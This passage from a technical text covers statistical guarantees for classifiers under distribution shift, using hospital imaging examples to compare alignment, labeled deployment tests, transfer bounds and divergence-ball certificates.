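This can happen even when the features keep all the useful information. According to Wang and Mao, Nguyen and colleagues defended KL alignment by showing that it cannot increase the label part if the features retain all the information that the inputs contain about the label. The features in Zhao and colleagues' example meet this condition under P, because adding 1 loses no information. But no input occurs under both distributions, so the original label part is undefined and the argument does not rule out the problem.

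Alignment is harmful in a more predictable way when label frequencies differ between hospitals. If the features have the same distribution at Mount Sinai and NIH, the model must diagnose pneumonia equally often at both. The true rates are 34.2% and 1.2%, so its two error rates must add up to at least 0.33. A model that makes no errors at Mount Sinai would therefore misclassify at least 33% of the NIH images. Zhao and colleagues use Jensen–Shannon divergence to prove a similar lower bound, but theirs is only 0.08 here.

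The effect also appeared on three sets of digit images with different label proportions. During domain-adversarial training, accuracy on the target digits rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy kept improving. Without target labels, a developer would not know when to stop. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) describes cases where alignment fails even when neither the label proportions nor the distribution of labels given the inputs has changed.

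Zhao and colleagues propose a bound that replaces λ* with the average difference between the two labeling rules, which is zero under covariate shift. They state it for any model class, but the proof needs the labeling rule to belong to the class. Otherwise the bound can fail, as it does in the example with 10¹² images when the class contains only the two constant rules. The class-restricted divergence is then zero and both hospitals use the same labeling rule, so the bound limits a model's error rate under Q to its error rate under P. The model that always answers 0 has an error rate of 0.5 under P, but if all deployment images have label 1, its error rate under Q is 1.

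### Assumptions that make a guarantee possible

A guarantee from unlabeled data needs an assumption that connects the labels under Q to those under P. Covariate shift provides this connection if every input that can occur under Q can also occur under P. The labels under P then determine the labels under Q, and R_Q is the average loss under P weighted by the density ratio. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that this overlap in inputs typically fails for high-dimensional data such as images.

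Unlabeled images can reveal a lack of overlap, for instance when a new scanner produces new colors, but they cannot prove that overlap exists. Better evidence would be that both hospitals use the same scanner models, staining protocol and rules for selecting patients. To check whether the hospitals also label slides the same way, the developer could ask the new hospital's pathologists to label slides from the old one. Disagreement would suggest that labeling practice differs, while agreement would support shared practice only for the kinds of tissue on those slides. Agreement also would not show that the disease looks the same in the new population.

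The developer can also assume that similar inputs rarely have different labels. Urner calls a version of this assumption probabilistic Lipschitzness and combines it with a limit on the density ratio to analyze nearest-neighbor methods, which give each input the label of the most similar training example. The assumption would rule out the labeling in which labels alternate from point to point along a line. Labeled data from P can show how often close neighbors have different labels under P, but they provide much less evidence about deployment images that have no close neighbors in the training data.

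Label shift assumes that each class looks the same at both hospitals and that no new classes appear. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a disease outbreak, in which more people have the disease but its symptoms stay the same. Under this assumption, the developer can work out the new class proportions from how often the model gives each answer, if its answers differ enough between classes. In the X-ray example, 36% = 90% × π + 30% × (1 − π) gives a pneumonia rate π of 10%. The paper uses such estimates to measure how well a model's predicted probabilities match actual frequencies at the new site, without labels from that site.

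Unlabeled data can contradict an assumption of label shift, but not one of covariate shift. Under label shift, the share of new X-rays showing the dark patch must lie between 30% and 90%, whatever the pneumonia rate, so a share of 95% would rule label shift out. In a real case, the results of Zech and colleagues' hospital detector rule out pure label shift between Mount Sinai and NIH without using any NIH labels. Under pure label shift, no kind of image could be more than 1/0.342 ≈ 2.9 times as common at NIH as at Mount Sinai. The detector classified 0.02% of Mount Sinai images as NIH, so it should have classified at most about 0.07% of NIH images that way, but it did so for more than 99.9%. Passing such a test would be weaker evidence, because a change within the classes can look like a change in their proportions.

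The remaining option is to assume that λ* is small and estimate a class-restricted divergence from unlabeled data. The developer should fix the features before making this assumption, because alignment can change λ*. Past deployments can partly support it. If a single model from the class had low error at each of 20 earlier hospitals, λ* was small for every pair of them. Applying that record to the next hospital assumes that images and labels are related in a similar way there, which only labeled cases from that hospital can test directly.

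## Using a few labeled examples from deployment

Suppose a pathologist at the new hospital labels 1,000 patches chosen at random from the images the classifier will meet there. If the developer uses none of them to train or choose the model, they are a held-out sample S′ from Q itself. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with 95% confidence,

R_Q(w) ≤ L_S′(w) + √(ln 20 / (2 × 1,000)) = L_S′(w) + 0.039.

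This limit has no shift term and requires no assumption about how the two hospitals are related. If the tumor classifier makes 327 errors on the 1,000 patches, its error rate at the new hospital is at most 0.366, or about 0.352 by the exact binomial calculation. The patches must be independent, so they should come from many slides.

### When a divergence bound can do better

With 10,000 held-out examples from P, the total variation bound is L_V + 0.012 + TV(P,Q). Ignoring sampling noise, this beats the direct test only if TV(P,Q) exceeds the true shift gap by less than 0.026. That can happen if the hospitals are almost identical, or if the model fails almost exactly where Q puts its extra mass. In either case, someone must justify a value for TV(P,Q), which can't be estimated from unlabeled data because here it covers images and labels together.

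A direct test often needs far fewer than 1,000 labels to give a tighter bound than total variation does. It needs 119 labels if the total variation exceeds the shift gap by 0.1, and 16 if the excess is 0.3.

Rare failures are the main exception. A test with no failures in 1,000 cases certifies only a failure rate below 0.3%. If the density ratio between Q and P is at most 10, 3 million failure-free trials under P certify a rate below 0.001% under Q. A direct test would need about 300,000 labeled deployment cases to match that. A vendor with both kinds of evidence can calculate each limit at 97.5% confidence and use the smaller one. The higher confidence level raises the direct test's margin only from 0.039 to 0.043.

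### Training on both samples

The developer may prefer to use the labels to improve the model. With n training examples from P and m from Q, Wu and colleagues study algorithms that minimize a weighted training loss,

L_α(w) = α L_S′(w) + (1 − α) L_S(w).

Setting α = 0 ignores the deployment data, α = 1 ignores the data from P, and α = m/(m + n) gives every example the same weight. For an r-sub-Gaussian loss, they prove

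|E[R_Q(W) − L_α(W)]| ≤ (α/m) Σ √(2r² I(W;Z′ⱼ)) + ((1 − α)/n) Σ √(2r²(I(W;Zᵢ) + D(P‖Q))).

The sum over the deployment examples Z′ⱼ contains no divergence term, because those examples come from Q. The sum over the examples from P is the source-only bound multiplied by 1 − α. Raising α therefore reduces the shift's contribution, but it also makes the model depend more on the few deployment examples, which increases I(W;Z′ⱼ).

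Wu and colleagues note that this dependence makes it hard to find the best α from the bound. They suggest weighting all examples equally when data are limited and moving α toward 1 as the samples grow. The bound covers only the difference between R_Q and the weighted training loss. To bound the excess risk, they again add the largest difference between R_P and R_Q, now multiplied by 1 − α, although their proof needs only the difference at the best model w*.

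In the Gaussian mean problem we can find the best α exactly. Let both distributions have standard deviation 1 and let their means lie Δ apart. The minimizer of the weighted squared error is the weighted average of the two sample means, and its excess risk under Q is

α²/m + (1 − α)²(Δ² + 1/n).

The first term is sampling error from the deployment data. The other combines the squared shift with sampling error from P. Setting the derivative to zero gives

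α* = (Δ² + 1/n) / (Δ² + 1/n + 1/m),

and the excess risk at α* is 1/(m + k), where k = 1/(Δ² + 1/n). The data from P are thus worth k extra deployment examples, and k can never exceed 1/Δ². For n = 10,000:

| Δ | m | Best α | Excess risk at best α | Deployment data only | Equal weight per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.050 | 0.0026 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.0007 | 0.0010 | 0.0022 |
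| 0.5 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.249 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.207 |

When the means are 0.5 apart, 10,000 examples from P are as useful as four from Q, and collecting more from P would not help. Weighting all examples equally is optimal only when Δ = 0, and at Δ = 0.5 it is much worse than discarding the data from P.

But the developer does not know Δ. With 20 deployment examples, the difference between the two sample means estimates Δ with a standard error of 0.22, which is too large to distinguish a shift of 0.05 from no shift.

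### An exact formula for one algorithm

For the Gibbs algorithm, the gap has an exact formula. This algorithm draws a model at random, with probability proportional to

π(w) exp(−γ L_α(w)),

where π is a prior fixed in advance and γ controls how strongly the draw favors models with low loss. At γ = 100, an increase of 0.01 in a model's weighted loss multiplies its probability by 0.37. As γ grows, the algorithm approaches ordinary minimization of the weighted loss.

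Bu, Aminian and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Generalization Error of Transfer Learning with Gibbs Algorithm*, prove that

E[R_Q(W) − L_S′(W)] = I_SKL(W;S′|S) / (γα).

Here I_SKL is the symmetrized KL information. Given S, let A be the joint distribution of W and S′, and let B be the distribution they would have if they were independent. Ordinary mutual information is D(A‖B), and I_SKL is D(A‖B) + D(B‖A).

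The proof uses the fact that this sum equals the mean of ln(A/B) under A minus its mean under B. For the Gibbs algorithm, ln(A/B) contains the prior, the loss on S, a normalizing constant and −γα L_S′(W). Only the last part depends on both W and S′, so the other parts have the same mean under A and B. The sum therefore equals γα times the gap, which is the expected loss on an independent deployment sample minus the expected loss on the actual one.

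Bu and colleagues also analyze two-stage training, which resembles the common practice of reusing a network's early layers. The developer learns shared parameters W_φ from P, freezes them, and applies the Gibbs algorithm to the remaining parameters W_c using only S′. The gap is I_SKL(W_c;S′|W_φ)/γ.

Unlike an upper bound, the exact formula shows that the gap is never negative, so on average the loss on the deployment examples used in training either underestimates the loss on new ones or matches it. The formula also lets us compare algorithms fairly, whereas upper bounds can rank them wrongly if one bound is looser than the other. The next table compares three ways to estimate 100 means using 10,000 examples from P and 200 from Q, with unit variances, a broad prior and a large γ. The two-stage method learns 90 means from P and 10 from Q.

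| Method | Exact gap | Excess risk, no shift | Excess risk, every mean shifted by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment data only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two-stage training | 0.10 | 0.06 | 22.6 |
| Equal weight per example | 0.02 | 0.01 | 24.0 |

The shift raises the deployment training loss and R_Q by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. A small gap therefore means only that the deployment training loss is an accurate estimate of R_Q. Bu and colleagues describe the choice between methods as a trade-off between bias from the source and variance from having few deployment examples.

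The exact formula also leads to a faster rate. For the 0–1 loss, the usual mutual-information argument limits the gap to √(I(W;S′|S)/2m), while the exact formula implies that I(W;S′|S) is at most γα times the gap. Combining the two gives

gap ≤ γα/(2m),

which is 0.025 for γ = 100, α = 1/2 and m = 1,000. The developer can calculate this limit without knowing Q, which is not true of I_SKL itself. But it grows with γ and becomes vacuous as the algorithm approaches ordinary loss minimization.

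Wu and colleagues analyze the same algorithm with a shift term. For N models with equal prior probability, a loss between 0 and 1 and the best γ, their result implies that the expected excess risk is at most

√(ln N · (α²/m + (1 − α)²/n)) + (1 − α)√(2D(P‖Q)).

This limit is smallest at α = 1 once m reaches ln N / (2D(P‖Q)). For 100 already trained tumor classifiers and the worse hospital, where D(P‖Q) is at least 0.17 nats, this threshold is at most 14 labels. The limit at 14 labels is 0.57, so it is a weak reason to discard the data from P. In the Gaussian problem, by contrast, the best α is always below 1, because giving P a small weight adds a penalty proportional only to the square of that weight.

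### Fine-tuning without the original data

A hospital often receives a trained model but not the data behind it. *Hypothesis transfer* means using such a source model, f′, together with m labeled deployment examples. Kuzborskij and Orabona (2013), in *Stability and Hypothesis Transfer Learning*, analyze a linear version that minimizes

(1/m) Σ (w·xⱼ − yⱼ)² + λ‖w − w′‖²,

where w′ holds the source model's parameters. A large λ keeps the fine-tuned model close to the source. For a source model of any other form, their algorithm fits a linear correction to its errors, limits the size of that correction to C, and adds it to the source model's predictions.

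They compare R_Q with the leave-one-out error, which is the average error on each example when the algorithm trains on all the others. The analysis replaces uniform stability with the weaker hypothesis stability, the average change in loss at a new point when one training example disappears. If the labels and the source model's predictions are bounded, and C is large enough to cover both, the mean squared difference between R_Q and the leave-one-out error is of order

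C² (min{C², R_Q(f′)/λ} + R_Q(f′)) / (mλ).

The bound uses the source model's risk at the new hospital, R_Q(f′), in place of a divergence. This risk multiplies the sampling error instead of adding to it, and the developer can estimate it from labeled deployment data. The published proof of stability applies a formula for the removed example to a new example, which is not valid in general. However, a direct calculation gives a bound of the same form with a smaller constant.

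With the paper's constants, labels of ±1, source predictions between −1 and 1, λ = 1 and m = 1,000, the limit on the root-mean-square difference is 0.46 without a source model. It falls to 0.29 if the source model's squared error under Q is 0.1, and to 0.09 if that error is 0.01. Using Chebyshev's inequality to get a 95% guarantee multiplies the last figure by about 4.5, to 0.41. Testing the source model directly on the same 1,000 examples gives a margin of 0.155, since its squared error lies between 0 and 4. The stability result is therefore more useful for explaining why leave-one-out error can guide tuning on small samples than for providing a guarantee.

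Kuzborskij and Orabona also argue that their algorithm resists negative transfer, in which the source model makes the result worse than learning without it. They prove that a bad source model does not slow the rate at which leave-one-out error approaches R_Q, but R_Q itself can still be high if λ keeps the learned model near a bad source. They propose giving the source model an adjustable weight and choosing that weight by leave-one-out error, with a penalty on large weights, so the algorithm can turn off a harmful source.

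Their follow-up, *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2014), covers any smooth nonnegative loss and a weighted combination of several source models. If the combination makes no errors under Q, the correction stays at zero and the training loss equals R_Q. If the combination is good but imperfect, the paper describes a gap of order 1/m instead of 1/√m. However, one term in the theorem is proportional to √(R_Q(f′)/m), so the faster rate requires R_Q(f′) to be of order 1/m. With a fixed source risk of 0.01, the rate is still 1/√m, although this term is ten times smaller than with a source risk of 1. *Hypothesis Transfer Learning with Surrogate Classification Losses* (2023) extends the stability approach to losses designed for classification.

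### Weighting examples one at a time

A single α gives every example from P the same weight, although some may resemble deployment data far more than others. Wu and colleagues' InfoBoost algorithm trains a series of classifiers and reweights the examples between rounds. Like other boosting methods, it raises the weight of examples the current classifier gets wrong. It lowers the weight of an example if the prediction for it changes when its part of the data is left out of training, using this change as a proxy for I(W;Zᵢ). It also lowers the weight of examples from P if a detector classifies them as not from Q, or if models trained separately on P and Q have different losses on them.

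The next table gives average accuracy under Q. The deployment samples were 10 images for the office photographs, 10% of the target data for the newsgroup posts and 1% for the digits.

| Data | Deployment data only | Both samples, equal initial weights | Best other transfer method | InfoBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office photographs | 59.4% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| Newsgroup posts | 91.2% | 84.7% | 92.3% | 93.2% |
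| Handwritten digits | 69.6% | 67.5% | 72.8% | 73.0% |

Combining the samples without regard to their origin did worse than ignoring P on two of the three benchmarks, as the Gaussian example would suggest for a large shift. InfoBoost beats the best alternative by at most about one point. On the digits its advantage is 0.2 points, while its standard deviation on individual tasks ranges from 1.6 to 6.3. The algorithm replaces the terms of the bound with rough substitutes, so its accuracy is not evidence that the bound is tight.

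### How a guarantee from labeled data can fail

Reusing the test labels for tuning is an easy mistake. As with held-out data from P, using them to choose among 100 models widens the margin, here from 0.039 to 0.062. If the developer also trains on the labels, Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to the model's loss on those examples. Using 500 for training and 500 for the final test restores the guarantee, with a margin of 0.055. Adjusting the model after seeing the test result and testing again on the same labels invalidates the guarantee.

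Non-random labeling is harder to notice. Suppose the classifier errs on 5% of the easy images, which make up 80% of the total, and on half of the hard ones, so its overall error rate is 0.14. If the pathologist skips the hard images, a test on 1,000 labels will typically give a limit near 0.05 + 0.039 = 0.089, which is below the true error rate. Labeling more easy images would only move the limit closer to 0.05. The developer should draw the cases at random before anyone looks at them and count any case that stays unlabeled as an error, which keeps the limit valid. Deliberately labeling more hard cases is also acceptable if the developer knows each image's chance of selection and uses it to reweight the results.

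Even a perfect test describes only the period in which the hospital collected the images. If the distribution then moves from Q to Q′, the bound again needs a shift term, TV(Q,Q′). If the hospital can justify assuming that the distribution changes by at most 0.01 per month, the margin after six months is 0.039 + 0.06 = 0.099. Otherwise it has to label new cases. With 1,000 new labels a month and a fixed model, a margin of 0.052 gives 95% confidence that all 12 monthly bounds hold at once, each for the month its labels came from.

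## Giving a guarantee before any deployment data exist

Before a new hospital has sent any images, the shift term has to be assumed. The guarantee therefore holds only if the hospital's distribution Q lies within a stated distance of the training distribution P, which no calculation on the training data can confirm.

Some proposed certificates for AI systems explicitly cover only the conditions used in testing. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical certificate for AI regulation, treats the certified failure rate as invalid once deployment moves materially away from the tested conditions. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies language models that judge other models' outputs, but only for a fixed generating model, sampling setup and distribution of prompts. Changing any of these requires recomputing the certificate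 on labeled data from the new distribution.

A guarantee given in advance must also allow for shifts that may never happen. Suppose 20% of the training images come from old slides, on which the error rate is 0.10 higher. If the vendor cannot rule out a hospital where half the slides are old, the guarantee must allow for an increase of 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, even if the share turns out to be 20% again. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that any valid certificate in a setting with two regimes must include an allowance of this form.

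To make such a guarantee useful, a vendor can try to justify a limit on the distance between P and Q, or rely on the model's record in many earlier environments.

### The worst case in a KL ball

A KL ball of radius ρ contains every Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. To find the highest risk in the ball, we use the Donsker–Varadhan inequality with Q as the inconvenient distribution, P as the convenient one and g = ℓ/λ. Multiplying by λ gives

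R_Q(w) ≤ λ D(Q‖P) + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ(w,Z)/λ)].

This holds for every λ > 0, and D(Q‖P) is at most ρ inside the ball. The worst-case risk is therefore at most

inf over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ(w,Z)/λ)].

This dual formula replaces a search over all distributions in the ball with a search over one number, and it uses only losses under P, which the vendor can measure.

The formula is usually exact. Donsker–Varadhan holds with equality when the density of Q is proportional to p(z)exp(ℓ(w,z)/λ), a reweighting of P called an exponential tilt. Lowering λ gives more weight to points with high loss and moves Q farther from P. At the λ where the tilted distribution's divergence from P reaches ρ, that distribution is in the ball and its risk equals the bound. If ρ is so large that Q can put all its mass on points with the highest possible loss, the worst-case risk equals that loss.

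If a classifier has a 5% error rate under P and ρ = 0.1 nats, the best λ is about 0.72 and the worst-case error rate is 0.072 + 0.100 ≈ 17.3%. The worst-case Q makes each misclassified point about 3.5 times as common as under P and every other point 0.87 times as common. For the 0–1 loss, inverting the binary KL divergence gives the same answer.

The dual formula also works for losses with more than two values. Suppose a second classifier has a loss of 0.5 on 10% of the points, so its average loss is also 0.05. Its worst-case risk in the same ball is only 0.128. When the loss is normally distributed under P with standard deviation s, the worst case is R_P + s√(2ρ), so the square-root bound derived earlier is exact for such losses. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann attribute this worst-case formula to Hu and Hong in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024).

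### Choosing the error rate instead of the radius

Few people have an intuition for 0.1 nats. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call the choice of a plausible shift size one of the biggest challenges in using worst-case measures. They ask instead for the highest acceptable risk y and calculate the smallest shift that could push the risk that high. This breakdown radius is

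inf {D(Q‖P) : R_Q(w) ≥ y} = sup over t of ty − log E_P[exp(tℓ(w,Z))].

The formula comes from the same inequality with g = tℓ. For the classifier with a 5% error rate and a limit of 10%, the breakdown radius is 0.0206 nats. The error rate stays below 10% for any Q closer to P than that, but may exceed 10% for a Q farther away.

For the plain 0–1 loss, the breakdown radius depends only on the error rate under P, so it is the same for any two classifiers that are equally accurate under P. Namkoong and colleagues describe two models of healthcare use whose accuracy was nearly identical on data from 2015 but diverged sharply in later years. An analyst can tell such models apart by averaging the loss within groups of patients and letting only the mix of groups change.

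Suppose one model errs on 5% of every group, while another errs on 25% of a group that makes up a fifth of patients and never errs on the rest. Suppose also that these rates stay fixed as the mix of groups changes. Changing the mix then cannot raise the first model's overall error rate. The second model's rises from 5% to 10% when the difficult group doubles to 40% of patients, a shift of 0.105 nats. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) uses a closely related calculation for label shift, where the groups are the classes.

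The breakdown radius is hard to estimate when losses are unbounded, because it depends on the largest losses under P and a sample contains few of them. For exponentially distributed losses and a limit of four times the mean, the results of Namkoong and colleagues imply an estimation error of order n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error then takes roughly 16 times as much data.

### A certificate that ignores the model's internals

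KL balls exclude any Q with images that have probability zero under P. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use Hellinger distance H instead. It is the square root of half the squared Hellinger divergence defined earlier, so it lies between 0 and 1 and stays finite when new images appear. For a classifier with error rate e under P and any Q within Hellinger distance ρ, their limit is

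R_Q ≤ e + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√((2 − ρ²)e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e),

provided that ρ² is at most 1 − √e. The vendor needs only the error rate, however large the network is. For the tumor classifier, with e = 0.034, the limit is 0.103 at ρ = 0.1, 0.205 at ρ = 0.2 and 0.331 at ρ = 0.3. It passes 0.5 at about ρ = 0.42.

The next table gives the smallest shift at which the classifier's error rate could reach 10%, or its actual error rates at the two new hospitals.

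| Error rate under Q | D(Q‖P) at least | Hellinger distance at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.044 nats | 0.10 |
| 0.213, better new hospital | 0.23 nats | 0.21 |
| 0.327, worse new hospital | 0.50 nats | 0.30 |

A vendor who had certified a 10% error rate with either ball would have made a valid statement that applied to neither hospital.

Weber and colleagues report the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the large network EfficientNet-B7. On a small synthetic problem, earlier Wasserstein certificates became looser as the network grew, while the Hellinger certificate was almost unaffected.

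They also tested a digit classifier trained on images where digits 0–4 were green and 5–9 were red, so color alone revealed which group a digit belonged to. It failed when the colors were reversed. If the classifier is always right on the original images and always wrong on the reversed ones, its error rate on a deployment mixture Q with 10% reversed images is 0.10. The Hellinger limit is also exactly 0.10, because the classifier fails on all of the new part of Q and nowhere else.

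The limit can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose a pneumonia classifier errs on 3.4% of the X-rays in each class, and the share of patients with pneumonia falls from 34.2% to 1.2%, as it does between Mount Sinai and NIH. If nothing else changes, the error rate remains 3.4%. But the Hellinger distance is 0.36, so the certificate guarantees only that the error rate is at most 41.5%. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that a ball large enough to contain a particular label shift also contains every other kind of shift of the same size.

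### Wasserstein balls and known transformations

If a new scanner changes every image slightly, the Hellinger distance can reach 1, but a small Wasserstein ball can still contain Q. In a ball of radius ε, the risk rises by at most bε, where b is again the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. A usable b is still hard to find for a deep network.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) removes the need for b. For each distance t, it finds the largest increase in loss that moving a data point by t can cause, then takes the smallest concave function above that curve. The value of this function at ε is an upper bound on the increase in risk. The method works even for the 0–1 loss. Suppose every correctly classified image in a sample is at least 0.5 from the nearest image that the model gets wrong. An image must then move at least 0.5 to become a new error. If the images move 0.05 on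 average, at most a tenth of them can move that far, so the error rate rises by at most 0.10.

Chu centers the ball on the sample rather than on P, so the radius must also cover the distance between the sample and P. For high-dimensional data, that distance shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) instead assumes covariate shift within a stated transport distance and bounds the risk using a verified limit on the model's sensitivity.

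Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, 2022) make the model less sensitive to changes in its inputs by randomizing them. For color shifts, the system multiplies the red, green and blue channels of each image by random factors before classifying it. If two versions of an image differ only moderately in color, they have similar distributions after randomization, so the model has a similar chance of classifying each correctly.

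Let ψ(t) be a concave, increasing limit on the total variation between the randomized versions of two images a distance t apart. The chance of a correct answer then differs by at most ψ(t) between the two images. Pairing the images from P and Q in the cheapest way and applying Jensen's inequality gives

accuracy under Q ≥ accuracy under P − ψ(ε).

Both accuracies refer to the randomized system. When Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the base-2 logarithms of the channel factors, ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. With σ = 10, one of the values Kumar and colleagues used, doubling one channel in every image lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

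Noise that strong usually leaves only one color channel visible. Kumar and colleagues also tried a simpler version that picks one channel at random, rescales it and discards the other two, so rescaling the original channels doesn't change what the classifier receives. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this version had a certified accuracy of 87.1% for color shifts of any size. Randomly rotating the hue gave 87.9% for hue shifts of any size.

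These certificates cover only the chosen transformation. Every image in Q must be a recolored image from P with the same label, so each class must be as common in Q as in P. This measure assigns an infinite distance to a new hospital with different tissue or a different share of tumors. Kumar and colleagues note that distances fixed in advance may not suit more complicated shifts, such as changes in weather.

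Training against a Wasserstein ball again requires choosing the ball's size. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves certificates for models trained this way, but notes that too large a perturbation budget can worsen performance on ordinary data.

A large ball can also exaggerate the probability of rare disasters. If a scenario with probability one in a million lies one unit away from ordinary cases, a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.01 allows its probability to rise to 1%. A limit of 0.01 nats on the KL divergence would allow a rise to only 0.16%. For this reason, *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) limits a weighted sum of transport cost and KL divergence.

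### Can anyone justify the radius?

Known physics is the firmest justification for assuming a limit on the shift. If a scanner's manufacturer guarantees that each color channel stays within about 7% of its reference brightness, the shift has length at most 0.17 in Kumar and colleagues' units. With σ = 10, accuracy then falls by at most 0.7 percentage points. The hospital can check the scanner, but the guarantee does not cover changes in patients or labeling.

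Experts can often give limits for named quantities, such as a pneumonia rate between 1% and 35%. If only that rate changes, reweighting the error rates within each class gives the exact range of the overall error, so the vendor doesn't need a ball. *The s-value* (2021) measures how small a shift could reverse the sign of a statistical estimate. It likewise considers shifts in one variable at a time while the other relationships stay fixed, and it recommends thresholds that depend on the shift expected between the two settings.

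No sample can give a useful upper limit on a KL divergence, so the vendor cannot measure how far the hospitals in past deployments were from P. Labeled data from those hospitals do show how much the error rate moved, and hence the smallest radius that would have covered them. For the tumor classifier, that radius is at least 0.50 nats. The theory of KL balls does not guarantee that the next hospital will be within the same radius.

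One may object that a KL ball contains the wrong distributions, whatever its radius. The worst Q in the ball makes the cases that the model gets wrong more common, so a different model would have a different worst Q, but hospitals do not select patients according to a model's errors. The ball also excludes a hospital where one image in a million shows a color absent from training, even though this could barely affect the error rate.

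Including implausible distributions in the set a guarantee covers makes the guarantee looser but not false, whereas leaving out plausible ones can make it irrelevant. A vendor should therefore choose the set based on the kinds of change it expects, and only then consider how tight the bound is. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) moves in this direction by allowing the nearest harmful shift to combine reweighted groups with altered data points. In one example, it looks for the nearest distribution that raises a classifier's error rate from 1% to 30%.

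### Counting past hospitals

A record of many deployments can support a guarantee without a measure of distance between distributions. Suppose a vendor has tested a fixed model at 19 hospitals that contributed nothing to its training, and that these hospitals and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 20 is equally probable. The next hospital is then no more likely to be the worst than any other, so the probability that the model's error rate there exceeds all 19 earlier ones is at most 1/20, or 5%.

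The argument allows for new colors, different patients, different labeling rules and sampling error. If the vendor has 1,000 labeled cases from each hospital, Hoeffding's inequality gives each one an upper limit 0.039 above its observed error rate. With at least 90% probability, the next hospital's error rate is no higher than the highest of the 19 limits. The other 10% covers a 5% chance that the next hospital is worse than all 19 and a 5% chance that the sample from the worst of the 19 understates its error rate by more than 0.039. Only the limit for the worst of the 19 has to hold, so the vendor doesn't need to correct for testing 19 hospitals.

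The number of hospitals limits the confidence, no matter how many patients each contributes. A 99% guarantee of this kind requires 99 earlier hospitals. The tumor classifier has results from only two new hospitals. Even if nobody used those results to choose the model, there could be a 1/3 chance that the next hospital's result is worse than both.

Exchangeability is also a strong assumption. It fails if the vendor sold first to large teaching hospitals and is now selling to small clinics, or if error rates rise as equipment ages. The vendor can look for a trend in the 19 results, but cannot test whether the next customer resembles the earlier ones. The guarantee also does not limit how high the error rate could be in the remaining 5% of cases.

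### Learning from many environments

If a vendor trains on the 19 hospitals as well as testing on them, the number of hospitals replaces the number of examples in the information-theoretic bounds. In domain generalization, the vendor trains one model to use everywhere. In meta-learning, the vendor learns shared settings U, such as a starting point for training, and each new hospital uses them to train its own model W on m local examples.

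Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, analyze what happens when the new hospitals come from a different population than the training hospitals. Their example is a health app trained on one population of users and deployed to another. Let Sᵢ be the whole dataset of hospital i, and let P_S and Q_S be the distributions of such datasets in the two populations. With N training hospitals and no data from the new population, the difference between the expected risk at a new hospital and the average training loss is at most

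(1/N) Σ √(2r²(I(U;Sᵢ) + D(P_S‖Q_S))) + E[(1/m) Σ √(2r² I(W;Zⱼ | hospital))].

The first sum runs over the training hospitals and the second over a new hospital's local examples. The theorem requires the training losses to be sub-Gaussian at both levels. More training hospitals can reduce I(U;Sᵢ), and more local examples can reduce I(W;Zⱼ | hospital), but neither reduces D(P_S‖Q_S). If the population of hospitals did not change, this divergence would be zero and the two information terms would be enough. Meta-learning therefore replaces the shift between individual hospitals in the bound with a shift between populations of hospitals.

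For domain generalization, the second sum is zero because the new hospital does no training. If the vendor uses 19 hospitals to choose among 100 existing models, the choice contains at most ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats of information about those hospitals. If the population doesn't change, the bound is therefore √(0.5 × 4.61/19) ≈ 0.35. If 20% of the training hospitals are rural but 50% of the deployment hospitals are, and rural and non-rural hospitals are otherwise unchanged, D(P_S‖Q_S) is at most 0.19 nats and the bound rises to 0.47. Both bounds apply to the average over new hospitals, and any single hospital could be much worse.

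*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) derives a similar bound, with separate terms for the shared settings, the local training and the mismatch between environments. Its general formula divides the divergence between datasets by the number of examples per task, which assumes that examples from the same task are independent. That assumption can fail when the tasks are random.

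Suppose a fixed model is always wrong at one kind of hospital and always right at another. If the first kind makes up 80% of training hospitals and 20% of deployment hospitals, the average error rates differ by 0.6. The divergence between the datasets is 0.83 nats, so with 100 examples per hospital, Liu's formula gives a limit of 0.064, which is below the true difference. Jose and colleagues' bound counts each hospital once and gives 0.645, which is valid.

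Liu also considers training on a broad set of tasks and deploying on a narrow part of it, which can make D(P‖Q) infinite. Using conditional mutual information instead, Liu finds that adding training tasks unrelated to the target may not help and can loosen the bound. A vendor preparing a system for rural clinics would learn more from another rural clinic than from several city hospitals.

For agents that act over many steps, small changes can add up. Liu's bound on the mismatch sums the largest change in the environment's response at each step, so a change of 0.001 nats per step over a horizon of 100 gives about 0.1 nats. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are discounted by 1% per step, the shift term in Liu's formula is about 45, while the total reward cannot exceed 64.

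### Features that should stay stable

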